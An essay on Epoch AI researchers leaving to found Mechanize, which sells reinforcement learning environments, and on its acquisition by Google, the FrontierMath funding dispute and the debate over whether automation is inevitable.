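People who study AI trends learn which abilities AI lacks, how to measure them, and who at the AI companies would pay for improvements. If they then go into AI development, their research may speed it up even if everything they published was harmless. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only part of this, because a researcher brings skills, contacts and a reputation as well as information.

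### From Epoch to Google

The founders announced the company in *Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They planned to build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data that would enable "the full automation of the economy". AI models would learn to use a computer, finish long tasks that have no clear measure of success, work with others and cope with interruptions. The founders estimated their market by adding up wages, which come to about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. A company selling automated labour would earn much less than that, since employers would mostly buy it to save money on workers.

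The backers included former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, investor Daniel Gross, Patrick Collison of Stripe, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, was also listed in the copy of the announcement that Zvi Mowshowitz included in *You Better Mechanize* that month, but the company's page no longer lists him.

Mechanize sells reinforcement learning environments to the leading AI companies, according to its job advert *Junior Software Engineer*. It doesn't train models itself. An environment gives a model a realistic task, such as adding a feature to a program or fixing a bug, and grades the result. Mechanize started with software engineering. In May 2026 it also released GBA Eval, which gives an AI agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch, according to 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026).

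Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* lists Mechanize as having 30 to 50 employees and raising $9.1 million in April 2026 at a valuation of $500 million. By August Google was negotiating a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, according to *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026). That is about $43 million for each of the 35 employees, though part of the money was for technology. 凤凰网 reported during the talks that Mechanize would keep its technology and give Google a non-exclusive licence, and that some of its staff would join Google to evaluate and develop models.

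Google completed the deal in September, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed that he had been at Google DeepMind since August, 16 months after he announced he was leaving Epoch.

### OpenAI's hidden role in FrontierMath

Epoch's ties to AI companies had caused a dispute three months before Mechanize's launch. In November 2024 Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems of which the best models solved fewer than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions.

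Some of the mathematicians who had written problems said they hadn't known this. Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch should have been more open. Its contract had barred it from naming OpenAI until around the time of the o3 announcement, and he thought Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch was also preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive.

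Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise. Epoch tested the public version of o3 that April and scored it at only about 10%, but OpenAI had used more computing power, a different version of the model and a different selection of problems in its own test. However, a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, by running the test on each new version of its model and keeping the training methods that raise the score. FrontierMath could have helped OpenAI in this way without anyone leaving Epoch.

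A contract like FrontierMath's would be hard to reconcile with the editorial independence Epoch now looks for when choosing partners.

### What the founders took with them

The researchers' move is well documented, but its effect is harder to judge because large companies were already trying to automate work and other firms also sold training environments. Google's reported offer suggests that the team had something scarce. But the team may have acquired it during 16 months at Mechanize, and most of its roughly 35 members were not among the three founders who came from Epoch.

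There is much less evidence that the founders took unpublished knowledge. Their main commercial idea was that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary jobs. Erdil and Barnett had argued this in Epoch's public newsletter in March 2025, so anyone could have read it and started the same company. Oliver Habryka wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks, and another critic said a tweet implied that Mechanize had bought intellectual property from Epoch. No terms of such a sale seem to be public. The same critic had accused the founders of developing their startup on a charity's money but, when asked for evidence, could point only to research that Epoch had published.

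Besiroglu had dealt with OpenAI over FrontierMath, so he presumably knew something about what a leading AI company wanted from a difficult test. That kind of knowledge could help someone sell training environments, and it isn't recorded in any document.

Evaluation methods transfer more easily, because a test and a training environment have the same parts: a task, a simulated computer to do it on, and a way to grade the result. An evaluator only records the grade, while a developer uses it to adjust the model and repeats the process many thousands of times. In December 2024, four months before Mechanize launched, former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo warned that publishing evaluations of AI's ability to do AI research, and raising awareness of them inside AI companies, was "very similar to the actions you'd take to accelerate automated AI R&D". After the launch, he added that researchers at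 AI companies had often described a lack of good evaluations as a bottleneck.

This shows that the skills are useful for both purposes, but not that Mechanize reused anything specific from Epoch, which had mostly collected data and made forecasts. FrontierMath tests mathematics, while Mechanize's environments imitate office work, and reinforcement learning with automatic grading was already standard at the AI companies by 2025.

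A good reputation can help a founder raise money and get meetings, but no backer seems to have said that Epoch's name influenced the decision to invest in Mechanize. Epoch's account on X reposted Mechanize's announcement and wished the founders well. Besiroglu told Ngo that the founders had never been part of the AI safety community, but Ngo still thought they had benefited from engaging with it.

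Reputation can be damaged in the other direction too. The Fortune article *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) quotes an X user who called the launch "approximate confirmation that Epoch research was directly feeding into frontier capability work". The launch didn't confirm this, because three researchers changing jobs is no evidence that anyone at an AI company had used their earlier charts. But it gave readers who already distrusted Epoch a reason to wonder whom its next benchmark was for.

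### Had Epoch ever been a safety organisation?

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, had "huge respect" for the founders' work at Epoch but saw Mechanize as one more entrant in the race to AGI, and thought it would be a huge loss for most people. Adam Scholl thought fully automating work was one of the most harmful goals anyone could pursue.

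Much of the anger came from people who had thought of Epoch as part of AI safety. Epoch had raised money and advertised jobs on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Open Philanthropy was a major funder. Habryka argued that Epoch had clearly communicated safety priorities online. He quoted Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, who had written three months earlier that he took AI risks seriously and thought they were "worth investigating and preparing for".

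Others thought the critics had misread Epoch. Tao Lin had talked to all three founders over several years and found that they discussed safety in good faith but never seemed opposed to faster AI development. "I don't feel betrayed", he wrote, because they had been allies in one context and no longer were. Barnett had spent years arguing against common views of AI risk on the same forum where people now expressed surprise. An Anthropic employee pointed out that Mechanize, unlike Anthropic, mostly didn't claim altruistic aims.

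Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch, said in a personal capacity that on balance he supported faster AI development so that people could benefit sooner. He wasn't very worried about a violent AI takeover, but he was concerned that AI might concentrate power or gradually reduce people's control. He had started Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of those risks as he learned more. He said that his colleagues held a range of views and that people who disagreed with him could still use Epoch's work, giving AI 2027 as an example.

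He also gave a personal reason, which upset some readers more than the rest of his argument. Some of his relatives were old, and whether rapid growth from AI came in 10 years or 20 might matter a great deal to them. He wouldn't accept a century's delay even if it cut the risk of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knew would probably be dead by then. He would seriously consider it if the risk fell by a factor of 100. Several people thought someone in his position should be more impartial. But most people alive today would face the same trade-off, so his argument favoured people alive now in general, and not just his family, over people who would live later.

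One commenter asked whether Epoch, which in February 2023 had sought donations to cover its work until September 2025, should have offered to return unspent money if its leaders' views had changed in the meantime. Donors who had given for accurate data got it, but those who had given to support people committed to slowing AI down might reasonably have wanted their money back. They would first have to show that Epoch had promised that commitment. Sevilla later said that Epoch is neutral on whether advancing AI is good, which leaves new donors less room for misunderstanding.

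Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, doesn't seem to have announced any change in its grants because of Mechanize. It would have had few ways to prevent the researchers' move. California, where Mechanize is based, refuses to enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join or start a competing business. A funder can probably rely more on choosing research that would be worth having even if the researchers later left for an AI company than on predicting their careers.

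### If automation is inevitable, why start a company?

The founders defended their choice in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), an essay published that October. They argued that technologies appear soon after they become possible, whoever is working on them. As examples, they noted that Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876, and that Spain and the Aztec empire both had irrigation, cities on grids, currency and standing armies despite developing separately for over 10,000 years. They also argued that governments have failed to suppress technologies that offer a large and immediate advantage, such as nuclear weapons and strong encryption. The founders concluded that somebody will build AI that replaces workers, because it will be far more productive than AI that assists them, and that the only choice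 is whether to hasten it or wait for others.

Some of their examples are weaker than they look. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. Governments also subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels, as it now often does. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs and wants developers to build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, so he has a stake in the answer.

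Drago also accuses the founders of acting as though they don't believe their own theory, because people who think an outcome is inevitable don't need to recruit anyone to bring it about. The founders' essay ends by inviting readers to "help accelerate the inevitable" by applying for a job. Drago's objection isn't quite fair, because someone who thinks an outcome is inevitable can still want it to happen sooner. The founders concede that people may be able to delay a technology, and Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025) quotes Besiroglu as wanting full automation to happen "as fast as possible".

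But this defence also weakens the inevitability argument as a reply to critics, most of whom were worried about speed. Mechanize's founders have a public-spirited reason to work on automation only if they can change when it arrives, and in that case they share responsibility for the timing and for any harm that follows from having less time to prepare. If a rival would have built the same environments a month later, Mechanize brought both the benefits and the dangers forward by at most a month. By the founders' own figure for world wages, workers earn about $164 billion a day, so even small changes in when full automation arrives matter to the founders as well as to their critics.

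Their example of GPT-4 allows for a delay of more than a day. They estimate that enough computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. Two years is short in the history of technology but long enough to pass a law or finish a good deal of safety research. The order of inventions can also matter, even if they all arrive eventually. The world may be safer if developers learn to monitor AI agents before those agents can run a company.

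The founders argue that faster automation would be good because they expect it to bring great wealth, medical cures and longer lives. *Water Above the Ocean* largely agrees that technology determines how societies develop, but criticizes the essay for spending only a paragraph and a half on these benefits and providing no evidence for them. Besiroglu had earlier told TechCrunch that wages could rise because people would be more valuable in roles that AI can't perform, but no such roles will remain if Mechanize fully achieves its aim. He added that people also receive income from rents, dividends and government welfare, but people without wages or assets would depend on welfare, which may not be generous.

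The founders' timelines explain much of their confidence. On Patel's podcast in April 2025, Besiroglu and Erdil said they didn't expect AI that could do everything a remote worker does until 2040 to 2045. Mowshowitz accepted that hastening ordinary automation could make sense if they were right, because people would enjoy the benefits long before AI became dangerous, but if they were wrong, Mechanize would shorten the time left to prepare. Progress so far counts against their forecast. Anthropic estimates that by August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. That still isn't every remote job, so the forecast could still prove right, but the case for hastening automation depends on it more than the founders acknowledge in their essay.

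Mowshowitz no longer worried about more money going into AI, but he cared which abilities a company chose to improve. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher at Cambridge, at first welcomed Mechanize on similar grounds, since he preferred specialised AI to general superintelligence. Ngo replied that coordinating with others and completing long tasks without clear goals were about as general as abilities get.

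### Where other forecasters have gone

Some of Epoch's early researchers applied similar expertise to AI safety and governance instead. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, one of the groups that now evaluate OpenAI's models from inside the company. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the paper on how falling costs spread AI's capabilities, went on to work on the governance of computing power. Paul Christiano left the Alignment Research Center to head AI safety at a US government institute in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo returned to forecasting after his time at OpenAI.

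In June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AGI was plausible by 2027. Sevilla has said that the essays rely heavily on Epoch's work. Aschenbrenner then started a hedge fund of the same name, which managed more than $1.5 billion by August 2025. Friedman, Gross and Collison backed both the fund and Mechanize.

Aschenbrenner raised money to trade on his own predictions, so his fund is clearer evidence of a forecaster turning a forecast into investment than anything reported about METR's chart. It is weaker evidence that the forecast sped up AI. Buying existing shares gives a company no cash, although a higher share price makes it cheaper for the company to raise money. Aschenbrenner also knew rich investors and had worked at OpenAI, so he might have raised a fund without publishing anything. Nobody seems to have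 counted how many trend researchers later join AI companies, safety groups or investment firms, so it is hard to tell whether Mechanize was part of a pattern.
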